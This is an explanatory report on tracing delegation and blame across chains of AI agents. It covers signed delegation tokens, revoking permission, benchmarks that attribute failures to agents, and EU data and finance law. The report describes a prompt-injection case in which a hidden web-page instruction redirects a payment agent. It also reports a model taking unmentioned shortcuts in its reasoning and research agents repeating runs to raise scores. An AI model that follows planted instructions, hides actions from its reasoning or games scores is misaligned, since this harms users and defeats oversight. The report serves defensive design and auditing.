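Each agent could add a signed entry to a small file that travels with the task, and anyone who receives the file could check the whole record within milliseconds. Several working versions exist, but there is no agreed standard. A valid record doesn't show that the work was good or that every agent added its entry. Agents can also keep acting for several seconds after someone withdraws their permission.

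### A token that lists the earlier agents

The simplest version uses part of OAuth, the standard behind "Allow" buttons. An OAuth permission is a token, a small file that one service issues and another accepts as proof. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can trade a token it has received for a new one that works at the next service. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published this method in 2020.

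Suppose the traveller in the plane ticket example lets the assistant, A, pay with a saved card. An authorization server, the computer that issues tokens, gives A a token that names the traveller. A sends it to the booking agent, B, which trades it for a token to call the payment agent, C. C then trades that token for one to call the bank. At each trade, the server can name the agent making it as the current "actor" and nest the earlier actors inside that agent's entry. The bank receives a token that names the traveller and C, with B nested inside C's entry and A inside B's.

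The token carries a record of the full chain, but the bank can't use the earlier hops to decide whether to allow the charge. It must consider only the token's main details and the current actor, C, which is the adjacent hop. Under the standard, earlier actors are "informational only and are not to be considered in access control decisions". If the bank hears that someone hacked B this morning, it can see B's name in the token but can't refuse the charge for that reason. The authorization server, however, can refuse to trade tokens with B.

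The list of actors is also optional. A server can instead issue a token that lets B impersonate the traveller, and the bank then can't tell the two apart. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for extending or preserving the list over several trades. According to *OAuth Actor Receipts*, another proposed extension, the bank also has to trust the server that issued the last token to have copied the earlier names faithfully. If that server leaves out B, the bank can't notice.

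### The traveller's request, signed

*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026), short for Human Delegation Provenance, proposes a token that makes such changes detectable. The token starts with a person's request, and each agent adds an entry to it instead of exchanging it for a new one. This table, with invented details, shows what the token might contain when C contacts the bank.

| Part of the token | What it records | Plane ticket example |
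|---|---|---|
| Version | The version of HDP | 0.1 |
| Header | Token number, session number, times of issue and expiry | Token 7F3A, session 52, valid for 24 hours from 10:00 |
| Principal | The person who authorised the task | Traveller 4471 |
| Scope | The request in ordinary words, and its limits | "Book a refundable flight to Lisbon under 300 euros"; confidential data; no more than three hops |
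| Root signature | The issuer's signature over everything above | Signed by the traveller's app |
| Hop 1 | Agent, time, planned action, previous hop, signature | A, 10:00:01, "Ask B to book a flight", follows the traveller |
| Hop 2 | The same details | B, 10:00:09, "Ask C to charge 240 euros", follows hop 1 |
| Hop 3 | The same details | C, 10:00:10, "Charge the card", follows hop 2 |

Each hop's signature covers the root signature and all the earlier hops, so if someone alters or removes hop 1, the signatures on hops 2 and 3 no longer match. To check the token, the bank needs only the issuer's public key, the session number and the current time, so it doesn't have to contact anyone. According to Dalugoda, checking a ten-hop chain takes under 2 milliseconds, and the token is 4 to 8 kilobytes.

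The scope field could prevent the mistake in the plane ticket example. Even if A leaves "refundable" out of its message to B, the traveller's own sentence reaches B with the token, and A can't edit it without invalidating the root signature. But HDP doesn't compare an agent's actions with the request, so B's developers would have to build that check themselves.

The token can also put a liability firebreak into practice. When a task reaches its hop limit or a risky step, the traveller can record a new approval by issuing a new token that refers to the old one.

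In the first version of HDP, the issuer's key signs every hop, so B's entry proves that the issuer recorded a hop for B, but not that B made it. To add an entry, B must either go back to the issuer or hold a copy of the issuer's secret key, which would also let B forge A's entry. Dalugoda plans a separate key for each agent in the next version.

Branching is awkward too, because each branch gets its own copy of the token. Prasad and colleagues' proposal also uses a separate token for each branch, and auditors have to put the tokens together.

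### When someone steals C's key

If each company has its own key, a thief can steal one. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) compares how well three kinds of record withstand such a theft. In the paper's system, the company that hosts an agent signs a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of everything the agent sends out, using a key the agent never holds. A second set of signatures records who delegated to whom.

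Those signatures have to link the records together. If A, B and C each signed a statement naming only itself, someone could remove B's statement and the other two would still be valid. Liu and Yu test three ways of linking them:

- In a signed linked list, each record contains a hash of the one before it, and the company taking on the task signs it.
- In a Merkle variant, each record contains a single hash computed from the whole path so far. This could let C prove that a particular agent was in its chain without showing the others, though Liu and Yu didn't test that.
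- In a co-signed graph, the company that hands over the task and the one that takes it on both sign the same description of the handover.

Suppose a thief with C's key wants a fraudulent charge to look like an order from a well-known travel company. The thief takes one of the travel company's real records, computes its hash, puts the hash in a new record and signs as C. The linked list and the Merkle variant accept the new record because neither requires evidence that the travel company hired C. The co-signed graph rejects it because the travel company's signature is missing.

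A pharmacist who doubted a drug's history had to make the same check by asking a distributor whether it had sold the bottle. With co-signing, the company confirms the handover when it happens.

| What the attacker has | What the attacker tries | Linked list | Merkle variant | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C's key | Claim that another company hired C | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| The delegator's key | Change the delegator's record after C has linked to it | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
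| One company's key | Rewrite the later hops within that company | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Both companies' keys | Invent a handover between them | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

Co-signing therefore doesn't help if B's and C's owners are working together, or if one company owns both agents. The delegator must also be online during the handover, and the delegation fails if the delegator refuses or takes too long to reply. Liu and Yu suggest using linked lists within a company and co-signing between companies.

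### A few more milliseconds

Checking the links takes very little time. On a laptop, it took an average of 24.3 microseconds for the linked list, 72.7 for the Merkle variant and 499.2 for the co-signed graph. Liu and Yu's abstract gives these as times per hop, but their results section gives them as times for chains with a depth of five. Even if they are times per hop, checking five co-signed hops would take only about 2.5 milliseconds.

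Liu and Yu also timed complete tasks on one computer. In each task, one agent found another through its A2A card, and the second agent called a tool through MCP and wrote an answer with a language model. Over 30 tasks per setup, the average time was 770.8 milliseconds without evidence and 813.1 with co-signing, an increase of 5.5 percent. Writing the answer took 681.3 milliseconds of the co-signed average. The simpler linked list averaged 826.2 milliseconds, slower than co-signing, so some of these differences are probably random variation. Co-signing added about 2 kilobytes of evidence to each task.

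In a separate test on three Amazon cloud servers, the system accepted all 1,000 valid co-signed paths and rejected a reused record, an unregistered delegator and a revoked key. Creating the evidence took an average of 3.651 milliseconds and checking it took 5.015. These times exclude encrypted connections, specialised key storage, the language model and a real authorization service. The researchers also controlled both signers, so the test doesn't show how quickly one company would sign for another.

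Liu and Yu then altered chains in 27,000 ways, for example by removing a middle hop or moving a record to another chain, and their software rejected every altered chain. They treat this as proof that the software follows its own rules, but not as evidence that it would stop every other attack.

### What a valid chain doesn't prove

Suppose B reads a web page with a hidden instruction to pay a different account. B passes the instruction to C, C pays, and both companies sign. Every signature is valid, but the chain doesn't include the web page because the page never held any of the traveller's authority. Surapani and colleagues therefore distinguish a record of who passed authority to whom from a record of where information came from.

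The chain may also leave out an agent. C could send the card details to a fourth agent, D, in an ordinary message and let D make the charge with C's credentials. The record would end at C with no visible gap, much as US drug records can omit a logistics firm that stores medicine without buying it. If the bank refuses every charge that arrives without a token, it will catch agents that act outside the chain, but not an agent that uses C's credentials.

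Finally, the bank needs a reliable list of which key belongs to which company. Liu and Yu assume someone vets the companies on this list. If anyone can join, a fraudster can register a firm with a convincing name and co-sign handovers with it. Safe Chain's supplier did something similar when it used a web domain that imitated a real distributor's to confirm a false drug sale.

Most agents don't yet produce this kind of evidence. Dalugoda cites the *2025 AI Agent Index*, which found that only one of 30 leading agents, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically. Surapani and colleagues found few documented systems that reliably trace agents' actions to a person, keep those actions within what that person delegated, and let the person contest them afterwards.

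### Withdrawing permission down the chain

If the traveller learns that B is faulty and withdraws B's permission, C may already have its own token. Under OAuth token exchange, cancelling the old token doesn't automatically cancel a token that B or C received in exchange for it. Jones and colleagues let each system's operator decide whether to pass cancellations on.

One remedy is to make permissions expire quickly. HDP has no list of cancelled tokens. Its tokens last 24 hours by default, and Dalugoda recommends a lifetime of minutes where security matters more. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a stricter method, in which an agent's credential stops working unless the agent above it regularly proves that it is still active.

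Another remedy is to check a central service for cancelled permissions. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) measured the delay for a broker, a program that checks an agent's permission before carrying out its request. The broker checked for updates every five seconds. After a cancellation, it took 2.6 seconds on average, and 5.2 at most, to start rejecting all of the agent's requests. With the average delay, an agent making ten charges a second could make about 26 more. When the broker lost contact with the central service, it rejected all requests once its stored information expired, so an outage would also stop agents whose permission was still valid.

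That test involved only one broker. If A, B and C each had to learn of the cancellation from the party above, and each step took as long as in the test, the news would take almost 8 seconds on average to reach C and might take nearly 16. If all three checked the same central service, each would know within about 5 seconds. Delays add up when each party has to wait for the one above, as they do in a food traceback, which is an argument for some central function even if companies keep their own records.

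*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulates a similar cascade after someone hacks a payment agent. Agents keep acting while the order to stop travels down the chain, though the simulation measures time in abstract steps, not seconds. It also includes limits on how many actions an agent can take before it must renew its permission. A limit of 60 charges would cap the loss even if the order arrived late.

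Cancelling every agent below B may stop too much. Suppose C also works for agent E, which the traveller still trusts. *VERA* (2026) defines the set of agents that should lose their permission as

*S* = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ *R*)

Here *G* is the network of handovers, *R* is the set of cancelled ones, and "\" means "without". Reach(*G*) is the set of agents that can be reached from the principal by following handovers. B loses its permission because no remaining path leads to it, while C keeps the permission it received through E. C's adjacent records list both B and E, but they don't show whether E's permission still leads back to the traveller. *VERA* leaves open how to spread such cancellations through large working systems.

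*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) notes that even a cancellation that reaches every agent can miss a message or reservation that an agent has already sent outside the chain. For example, an airline could keep holding a seat after B and C have both stopped.

It can also be hard to tell when a cancellation is complete. In an example from *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026), eight gateways to an agent's tools each store a copy of its permission. A gateway may receive the cancellation and still act on its old copy. A failed charge could mean that the cancellation worked or that the whole system is down. The traveller would need evidence that every gateway refused the cancelled agent while still serving others.

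### Showing the path only to those who need it

A history that every agent can read exposes the companies' suppliers and possibly the traveller. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what identifying an agent means for the person it acts for. HDP tokens are signed but not encrypted, so C can read the traveller's full request. The issuer can use a code instead of a name, but if B removes the traveller's details before passing the token on, the root signature fails. C could then keep the token for an audit but couldn't use it as proof of permission.

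Prasad and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure:

| Level | What the bank might see | Example in the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Full | A, B and C | An emergency change to critical infrastructure |
| Subset | A and C | A regulated review of a merger |
| Current actor only | C | A bank's processing of wire payments |

At each level, the bank can either trust the authorization server's account of the chain or require stronger evidence. If it requires stronger evidence, each agent signs a proof of its own step, and the token carries a hash built from all the proofs so far. The bank can't read the other agents' names from the hash. If something goes wrong, an investigator can collect the proofs and compare them with the hash, which would reveal any that someone had changed or left out.

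This design assembles the path on request and protects it against tampering. The bank would normally see only its neighbour in the chain, like a US pharmacist now that a drug's history no longer travels with it. But A, B and C couldn't rewrite their parts of the path afterwards without an investigator noticing. An optional extension lets the recipient sign a statement accepting responsibility for a handover, so both sides would have confirmed it.

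The design depends on someone keeping the proofs, perhaps long after the agents have stopped running. The authorization server has to know enough of the path to decide what each recipient may see, so the companies must trust its operator. A bank that sees only C can't refuse a charge on the grounds that B was involved. Prasad and colleagues would let a service base its decisions on earlier agents, but only if its token reveals them. Every token for the same task also carries the same task number, so two companies that compare their tokens could discover that they worked for the same traveller.

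None of these signatures shows which program B or C was running. Remote attestation with special hardware can show this, but mainly between two parties at a time. Forough and colleagues describe why it is difficult to extend along a chain. Suppose A has checked B's hardware and B has checked C's. Whether the traveller can trust C still depends on what each check covered and whether anyone authorised B to vouch for C. A complete method would also have to handle outdated proofs, cancelled permissions and limits on what each agent may delegate. Forough and colleagues found that nobody has proposed one, although shared ledgers solve part of the problem.

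### Where the standards stand

OAuth token exchange is an established standard, but most of the work on chains of agents is still in draft. The minutes of an OAuth meeting on 1 June (IETF, 2026) mention 32 drafts about agents and delegation in the previous six months, seven of them on how delegation should work. One participant had used Claude to find and sort the drafts because there were too many for one person to read.

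Anyone can submit a draft. Flanagan (2026) cautions in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that a proposal doesn't become a standard just because a working group discusses it. HDP was still an individual submission in March 2026. Prasad and colleagues' draft dates from June and expires on 17 December 2026.

One draft that has gone further is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), which describes how to apply existing standards to agents instead of inventing a new protocol. Its authors include staff of Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and the identity company Okta. According to the draft's IETF page, a working group has adopted it, and it continues under the name AIMS, for AI Identity Management System. In the minutes from 3 June (IETF, 2026), one participant asked the group to make sure it covered chains of several agents. Another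 comment was that the draft seemed more like a "shopping list of standards".

In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) come closer to a common record of every hop. They want audit records to link what the user intended with who delegated the task, what permission each agent had and what it did. Flanagan reports that the IETF's recent San Francisco meeting included an exploratory session on tracing agents' delegation. Such sessions can come before the IETF forms a working group.

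The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in to online services, is considering a proposal by Dick Hardt called AAuth. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White have independently proposed a different system, also called AAuth, that would extend OAuth.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a series of blog posts on agents' identity and permissions. Fisher (2026) argues for a strong identity foundation in *Back to the Future*, and Booth (2026) discusses design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. These posts don't set a standard. Until a standards body does, companies whose agents hire each other will have to agree on a record format themselves.

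## Does a complete trace show which agent caused a failure?

A complete trace shows which agents took part and what each one did, but often not whose error caused the failure. On the benchmark that began this research, leading AI models of 2026 still fail to identify the decisive step in about half of cases. They do much worse when the record leaves out what each agent was told or what it decided. Some failures also have several causes, or no agent at fault.

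### Taking part, acting last and making the difference

Suppose the traveller in the plane ticket example also says to pay only after the airline confirms that the fare is refundable. The assistant, A, passes this on word for word. The booking agent, B, reserves a seat and sends the payment agent, C, a summary: "Charge 240 euros to this card." C charges the card, and the fare turns out not to be refundable.

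A list of hops would show that all three agents took part, and the traveller's card statement would show that C acted last. But B caused the loss by leaving out the condition. If B had included it, C would have waited for the airline's answer and the traveller would still have the 240 euros.

That last finding is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if one step had been right. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) uses this idea to define the decisive step in a failed run. *K* is the set of steps at which replacing only that step's action with the ideal action, then letting the run continue, turns failure into success. The decisive step is the earliest of these, min(*K*).

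A's message is step 1, B's summary is step 2 and C's charge is step 3. Correcting step 1 changes nothing, because A's message was already right. Correcting step 2 prevents the loss, and so does correcting step 3 if the ideal action for C was to hold the payment. *K* is therefore {2, 3}, the decisive step is 2, and B is responsible.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a different rule in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. They look for the step at which failure became inevitable, and they hold a later agent responsible for missing a mistake if that agent's job was to catch it. Their rule would blame C if its job included asking about conditions before every charge. The messages are the same whether or not C had that job, so an investigator also has to know what C had agreed to check.

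An investigator can test a counterfactual by rerunning the task. *ReplayRCA* (2026) restores a failed run to the moment before the suspect step, substitutes a corrected action and lets the same agent continue several times. It also repeats the original action as a placebo, because agents vary from run to run and a second attempt may succeed by luck. If B's corrected summary led to success in nine runs out of ten and the original in three, the correction would have raised the success rate by 60 percentage points. Holding the payment at step 3 might raise it just as much, so an effective fix doesn't have to be at the earliest cause.

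Rerunning a chain is harder when several companies own the agents, since each would have to run the same version again. Du and Chen (2026) explain in *Audita* that a replay is exact only if the investigator can keep the model and its settings the same. If another company hosts the model, repeated replays give only statistical evidence.

### From one step in seven to about half

Most of this research uses AI models to investigate failures. It builds on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, in which human experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. Du and Chen report that the best early methods identified the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the right step in 14.2 percent.

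The accuracy figure for agents overstates how well the methods work. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that on one part of the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8 percent of cases but the right step in only 6.9 percent. On the other part, a run involves 3.6 agents on average, so a random guess would name the right one more than a quarter of the time. If a model identifies the right agent but the wrong step, the agent's owner doesn't learn what to fix, and the finding is hard to defend if the owner disputes it.

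Newer models are much better at finding the decisive step. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 126 of the Who&When failures. GPT-5.5 found the decisive step in 45.2 percent of them, compared with 11.9 percent for random guessing. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2 and 50 percent in repeated runs. For the main comparison, Zhao and colleagues cut each step to 1,500 characters, which may have removed useful evidence.

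Specialized methods can help further. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has a model map which steps influenced which others before naming a cause. The method found the exact step in 55.2 percent of cases and came within three steps in 84 percent. *ASCon* (2026) reports 81.6 percent accuracy in identifying the agent and 63.9 percent in identifying the step, but its main test isn't Who&When, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

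A perfect score may not be possible, because experts also disagree. When Chen and colleagues had experts label failures independently, their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one failure can have several valid explanations, depending on which strategy the investigator thinks the agents should have followed.

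*Who&When Pro* avoids this problem by creating failures whose cause is known. It exactly replayed the start of a successful run and then inserted an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* kept only the cases in which the error turned success into failure, which gave 12,326 failed runs. These labels are much more reliable, but inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

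### What a thinner record hides

The closest test of this report's question comes from Chen and colleagues, who collected 220 failures from three agent systems. They gave an AI investigator the whole trace or a reduced version of it, along with the correct answer to the task:

| What the investigator could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66 percent | 30 percent |
| Everything except the description of the task and system | 57 percent | 23 percent |
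| Everything except the agents' inputs | 56 percent | 19 percent |
| The agents' outputs only | 54 percent | 17 percent |

The full trace helped much more with identifying the step that caused the failure than with identifying the agent. Letting the investigator rerun parts of the task further raised its score for steps, from 30.3 to 33.3 percent.

The thinnest version still contained every agent's outputs, so it covered every hop but in less detail. In adjacent-hop tracing, even the most detailed record stops at the next agent. None of these studies directly compares an investigator who sees the whole chain with one who sees only the messages between two neighbours. Chen and colleagues do show that a record can cover every hop and still have too little detail to explain a failure.

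Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, went further and removed the content of the agents' decisions. They simulated 216 failures in which a chain of components had to update one record, such as a customer's order. One component picked a reference to the wrong record, and the mistake wasn't visible until a later component followed the reference and changed that record.

Five AI models then read several versions of the traces from the same runs. With the full trace, they found the original error in 33.8 to 97.2 percent of cases, depending on the model. Three reduced versions kept facts such as which component acted and whether it succeeded, but left out the decisions. With these, the models still recognised almost every failed run, but found the original error in at most 0.5 percent of cases. About 98 percent of their answers pointed to the step that changed the wrong order. In the plane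 ticket example, this would mean blaming C because C charged the card.

The low scores partly follow from the design, because Zhu and Pu built pairs of failures that look identical once the decisions are removed. But they found a similar pattern in 218 of the natural failures that Chen and colleagues collected. The five models found the decisive step in 9.6 to 24.3 percent of cases with the full trace and in none with the content removed. The full-trace scores are also far below most scores on the simulated failures, which is a reason for caution about results from inserted errors.

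An investigator should also recognise when the evidence is inconclusive. Zhu and Pu showed the models evidence that fitted two origins equally well and told them to answer that it was insufficient. Claude Opus 5 named a single origin anyway in 12.5 percent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4 percent, GPT-5.5 in 87.5 percent, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in every case. Telling the models to first rule out the alternatives cut the rate to zero for Claude Opus 5 and to 13.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol also became more likely to withhold an answer when the evidence was sufficient. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max still named an origin every time.

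*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) filters out irrelevant detail before a model looks for the cause of a failure. This raised GPT-5's accuracy by 17.9 points in identifying the agent at fault and by 13.6 points in identifying the step. The paper's best combination of methods reached 72.3 percent for agents and 50 percent for steps. Companies therefore have reason to keep detailed records, but an investigator may do better with a selection from them.

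In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) tested a setup closer to adjacent records than to a complete trace. Each agent in a failed task reviewed a log filtered to its own part, wrote a private report and voted on the cause. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the combined votes were more accurate than a single AI evaluator that had the whole log, by up to 50 percentage points.

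This doesn't show that partial records are better than full ones, because the votes together drew on every agent's log. Several agents also judged each case instead of a single evaluator, though they all ran on the same model as the evaluator. The vote count also used the true number of culprits, which may have given it an advantage. But when the agents read each other's reports before voting, they tended to agree on the same culprit, often the wrong one. An investigator who assembles a path on request could therefore ask each company for its account before showing it the others'.

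### Measuring how far back a record goes

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures of how well a record preserves a chain of delegation, which runs from the agent that carried out an action back to the principal. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which the record shows the whole chain. Attribution chain depth is the average number of parties the record shows per relevant action, counting back from the agent that acted and stopping at the first gap.

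Suppose the relevant actions are B's fare search, B's reservation and C's charge. The first two have chains of three parties (B, A and the traveller), and the charge has a chain of four. If each company keeps only adjacent records, the scores depend on which companies have answered the investigator:

| Records in hand | Parties found for the search, reservation and charge | Completeness | Depth |
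|---|---|---|---|
| C's | 0, 0 and 2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| B's and C's | 2, 2 and 3 | 0 | 2.3 |
| A's, B's and C's | 3, 3 and 4 | 1 | 3.3 |

Once every company has answered, adjacent records score as well as a full-chain record. But completeness stays at zero until A's owner replies, because only A's records name the traveller. Depth measures the progress made before then.

Nian and colleagues define both measures but don't report values for any system. Their closest result comes from a program that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. The program added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. It reliably recorded which agent made each call, but only part of the delegation chain behind it.

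*When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) describes a way to recover which agent wrote which text when the logs are gone. The method gives each agent's word choices a faint statistical pattern that someone with the right key can detect later. In tests with four to six agents, it matched 82 to 87 percent of the text to the agent that wrote it. In a harder test without agent identifiers, accuracy fell to between 21.5 and 24.5 percent, though other methods reached at most 4.2 percent.

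Even a perfect score on both measures would show only who took part. The chain behind the charge is C, B, A and the traveller, no matter which agent dropped the condition.

### What even a full trace can leave out

Some traces include the reasoning a model writes as it works, but the model may not mention everything it does. Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that after one training run, a model more often took shortcuts without mentioning them in its reasoning. By contrast, when Epoch AI's reviewers read the working records of the two research agents described earlier, they found that the agents had openly discussed repeating runs to get a better score.

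If B skipped the airline's confirmation, its written reasoning might therefore not show it. A log of B's tool calls would be better evidence, because it would contain no query to the airline.

Agents can also influence each other outside the recorded messages. B might change a shared calendar that C reads, or a person might give C an instruction by phone. Du and Chen point out that nobody can detect such influence from the message record alone, so their method can clear an agent completely only if all influence passes through recorded messages.

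*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes cases in which a fact appears in a conversation between two agents but never reaches the matching field in either agent's records. If A and B each later rely on a booking form with no field for "pay only after confirmation", both forms may look complete and agree with each other, and only the original messages would reveal the condition.

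### Several culprits, or none

Changing one step at a time fails when two errors would each have caused the same loss. Suppose A drops the traveller's condition, and B's software deletes all conditions from its payment orders. Correcting only one of these errors doesn't prevent the loss, because the other still removes the condition. *K* is therefore empty, and no step is decisive under the definition.

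*DCFA* (2026) handles joint errors by choosing the one whose correction reduces the failure most, but here neither correction helps on its own. Du and Chen instead look for the smallest set of changes that would have prevented the harm. In the simplest case, if that set has *m* changes and all are necessary, each gets a degree of responsibility of 1/*m*, so A and B would each get one half. These degrees needn't add up to one, and Du and Chen don't intend them as shares of the compensation.

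Joint causes may be common. Du and Chen tested a system in which three agents solved maths problems and another combined their answers under a fixed rule. In 138 of 145 failures, both a solver and the combining agent were causes. The set-up partly explains this, since the combining agent had a duty that would have prevented most of the failures. But in 58.7 percent of the Who&When traces, an agent with a checking or coordinating role stayed silent during the decisive error, and the benchmark attributes the failure to a different agent.

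An agent can also be a cause of a failure without doing anything wrong. Suppose B's owner secretly programs B to pay the wrong account whenever a request mentions Lisbon, and A sends such a request. A different message from A would have prevented the loss, so A's message counts as a cause. Du and Chen therefore find an agent culpable only if it also broke a duty of its own. When they changed the duties but not the facts, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8 percent of cases. Culpability thus depends largely on contracts and rules, which a record of messages may not include.

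Duties matter most when the error was a failure to act. In one set of simulated accidents, a machine struck a worker because nobody had ordered it to stop. AI judges blamed an innocent party in 67 to 100 percent of runs unless the list of suspects included whoever should have given the order. In 300 other simulated accidents, which had no culprit, the judges always named one, although the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. Du and Chen mainly used an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, but two of the newer models that Zhu and Pu tested left the question open just as rarely.

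*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an incomplete record, a complete record in which the decisive step is hard to identify, and harm with no decisive step. It treats the first two as problems that better record-keeping can solve. This seems too optimistic about the second, since even the best investigators miss many decisive steps with a complete record.

In the third case, the harm comes from many actions that are each reasonable. Suppose 500 assistants each reserve a seat on the same flight to Lisbon while their travellers decide whether to go. The flight looks almost full, so the airline's software raises the fare above 300 euros. Cancelling any one reservation would not lower the fare, so only the group can be responsible. A complete record of one traveller's chain would not include the other 499 reservations.

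## What do existing laws require a principal to see?

Under EU privacy and finance laws, a company should know which firms work behind its direct supplier, but it can leave much of the checking to that supplier. Neither set of laws requires a step-by-step record of each task. The EU's AI Act will require some AI systems to keep logs, but not before December 2027. In California, a company can no longer defend itself by arguing that its AI acted on its own.

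These duties fall mainly on companies. The traveller in the plane ticket example is the principal but doesn't have to inspect anyone. An employer that used the same agents to book trips for its staff would be the principal and would probably have some of these duties.

| Rule | Force | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 28 (personal data) | Binding | May 2018 |
| EU regulators' opinion on Article 28 | Guidance | October 2024 |
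| EU standard on subcontracting in finance | Binding | July 2025 |
| AI Act duties for high-risk systems | Binding once they apply | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Singapore's framework for AI agents | Voluntary guidance | January 2026 |
| California's AB 316 | Binding | January 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Binding through national laws | Products sold after 9 December 2026 |

### Every name in the chain

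Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that decides why and how to use personal data is a controller, and a company that handles the data on the controller's behalf is a processor. Suppose the owner of the assistant, A, is the controller. The owner hires the booking agent, B, as a processor, and B hires the payment agent, C, as a sub-processor.

Under Article 28, B needs the controller's written permission to hire C and must impose the same data protection duties on C by contract. If C breaks those duties and leaks the traveller's card number, B is fully liable to A's owner for C's failure.

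This looks like adjacent-hop accountability. Denmark's privacy regulator asked whether the controller needed to identify only the first line of sub-processors. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, said no in *Opinion 22/2024* (2024). Controllers should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor "readily available at all times", however low the risk. B should supply these details without waiting for a request and keep them up to date.

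One reason is that travellers can ask who received their data. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the controller must normally name the actual recipients if a person asks. The controller also has to react quickly when a firm further down the chain leaks data. The EDPB adds that a firm in the middle may be unreachable, unwilling to help or insolvent, in which case the controller needs to contact another firm. Food investigators often could not do this when a firm did not respond.

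The list can become long. If a separate processor ran each of the 39 agents below A in the earlier branching example, A's owner would need contact details for all 39 processors.

Even a complete list may not show who handled a particular booking. If B uses ten payment agents, the list can include all ten although only one charged this traveller. To answer the traveller's request for names, A's owner would need a record that connects the booking to C. The GDPR normally gives the owner a month to reply, compared with the 24 hours that US food and drug firms get.

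### How much to check

Article 28 also requires controllers to use only processors that offer "sufficient guarantees" of data protection. The EDPB extends this to every sub-processor, so the controller must check C's guarantees as well as know that C exists. This duty applies at every level of risk, but the amount of checking varies.

For a routine booking, A's owner could rely on what B reports about C, provided the information seems complete and accurate. If the traveller asked for wheelchair assistance, the booking would reveal something about their health, and A's owner might have to examine C's safeguards more closely. The owner could send a questionnaire, read an independent audit report or inspect the company.

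The controller doesn't have to collect every contract in the chain. The EDPB recommends checking a sample and asking for a particular contract when there is a reason for doubt, such as a data leak. In the 39-agent example, A's owner has three contracts of its own, which leaves 36 between other companies, so checking one in ten would mean reading about four. Under the European Commission's standard contract terms, B can black out business secrets before handing over a copy.

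A contract has the same weakness as a signed report from B. It can require C to encrypt card numbers, but the EDPB notes that contract clauses can't by themselves show that anyone carries out the safeguards. B's liability doesn't relieve A's owner of responsibility either, because the controller makes the final decision on each sub-processor and must be able to show that it checked them. A traveller who suffers harm can claim the full amount from any company legally responsible for it, and that company can then recover the others' shares.

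The opinion isn't law, but a national regulator that ignores it can face a binding decision from the EDPB. In *EDPB Opinion How far down the supply chain do controller duties extend*, the law firm HSF Kramer expects the opinion to place significant extra burdens on controllers.

Permission may be the hardest requirement for agents to meet. If A's owner has to approve each sub-processor individually, B must treat silence as a refusal. If A's owner has given general permission, B still has to announce any new sub-processor and allow time for an objection. B therefore can't send C the traveller's details a second after finding C's agent card, unless C is already on an approved list. B could still choose instantly among approved firms.

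All this assumes that B and C are processors. A payment company that decides for itself how to use customers' data is a controller, and Article 28 doesn't govern its relationship with B. The EDPB leaves companies to work out their roles from the facts, and a regulator can review their conclusions. Companies in two chains that pass on the same data could therefore have different duties.

### What a payment firm has to record

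The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to EU banks, insurers, payment firms and other financial companies since January 2025. It mainly addresses the risk that a technology supplier's failure could interrupt a financial service.

Suppose C's owner is a licensed payment firm. It pays for a fraud-screening agent, D, which depends on an AI model that another company, E, hosts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) requires C's owner to keep a register of its technology suppliers and rank them by distance from the firm. D's owner is rank 1, and E, as a subcontractor, has a higher number.

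C's owner must record all its direct technology suppliers in the register, but only some subcontractors. E belongs there if fraud screening supports a critical or important function and E "effectively underpins" the service. Subcontractors that meet the second condition include any whose disruption would impair the service's security or continuity, but not, for example, a company that designs D's brochures.

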